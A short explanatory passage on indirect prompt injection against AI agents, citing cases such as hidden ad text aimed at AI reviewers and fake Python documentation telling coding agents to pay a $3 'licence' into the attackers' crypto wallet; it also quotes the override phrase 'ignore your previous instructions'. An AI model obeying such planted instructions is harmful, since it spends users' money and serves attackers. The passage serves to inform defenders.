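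A few attackers on live websites are more careful. Nine of the 43 attacks on GitHub named the target agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had apparently read the project's settings. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed reviewer.

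Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports a campaign found by the security company Zscaler. The attackers built fake documentation for a Python library and pushed it up the search results. They used the page to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to their own cryptocurrency wallet. An agent trained to look for "ignore your previous instructions" would find no such phrase on the page. It would have to question whether the user would want to make a small purchase that seems to help with the task.
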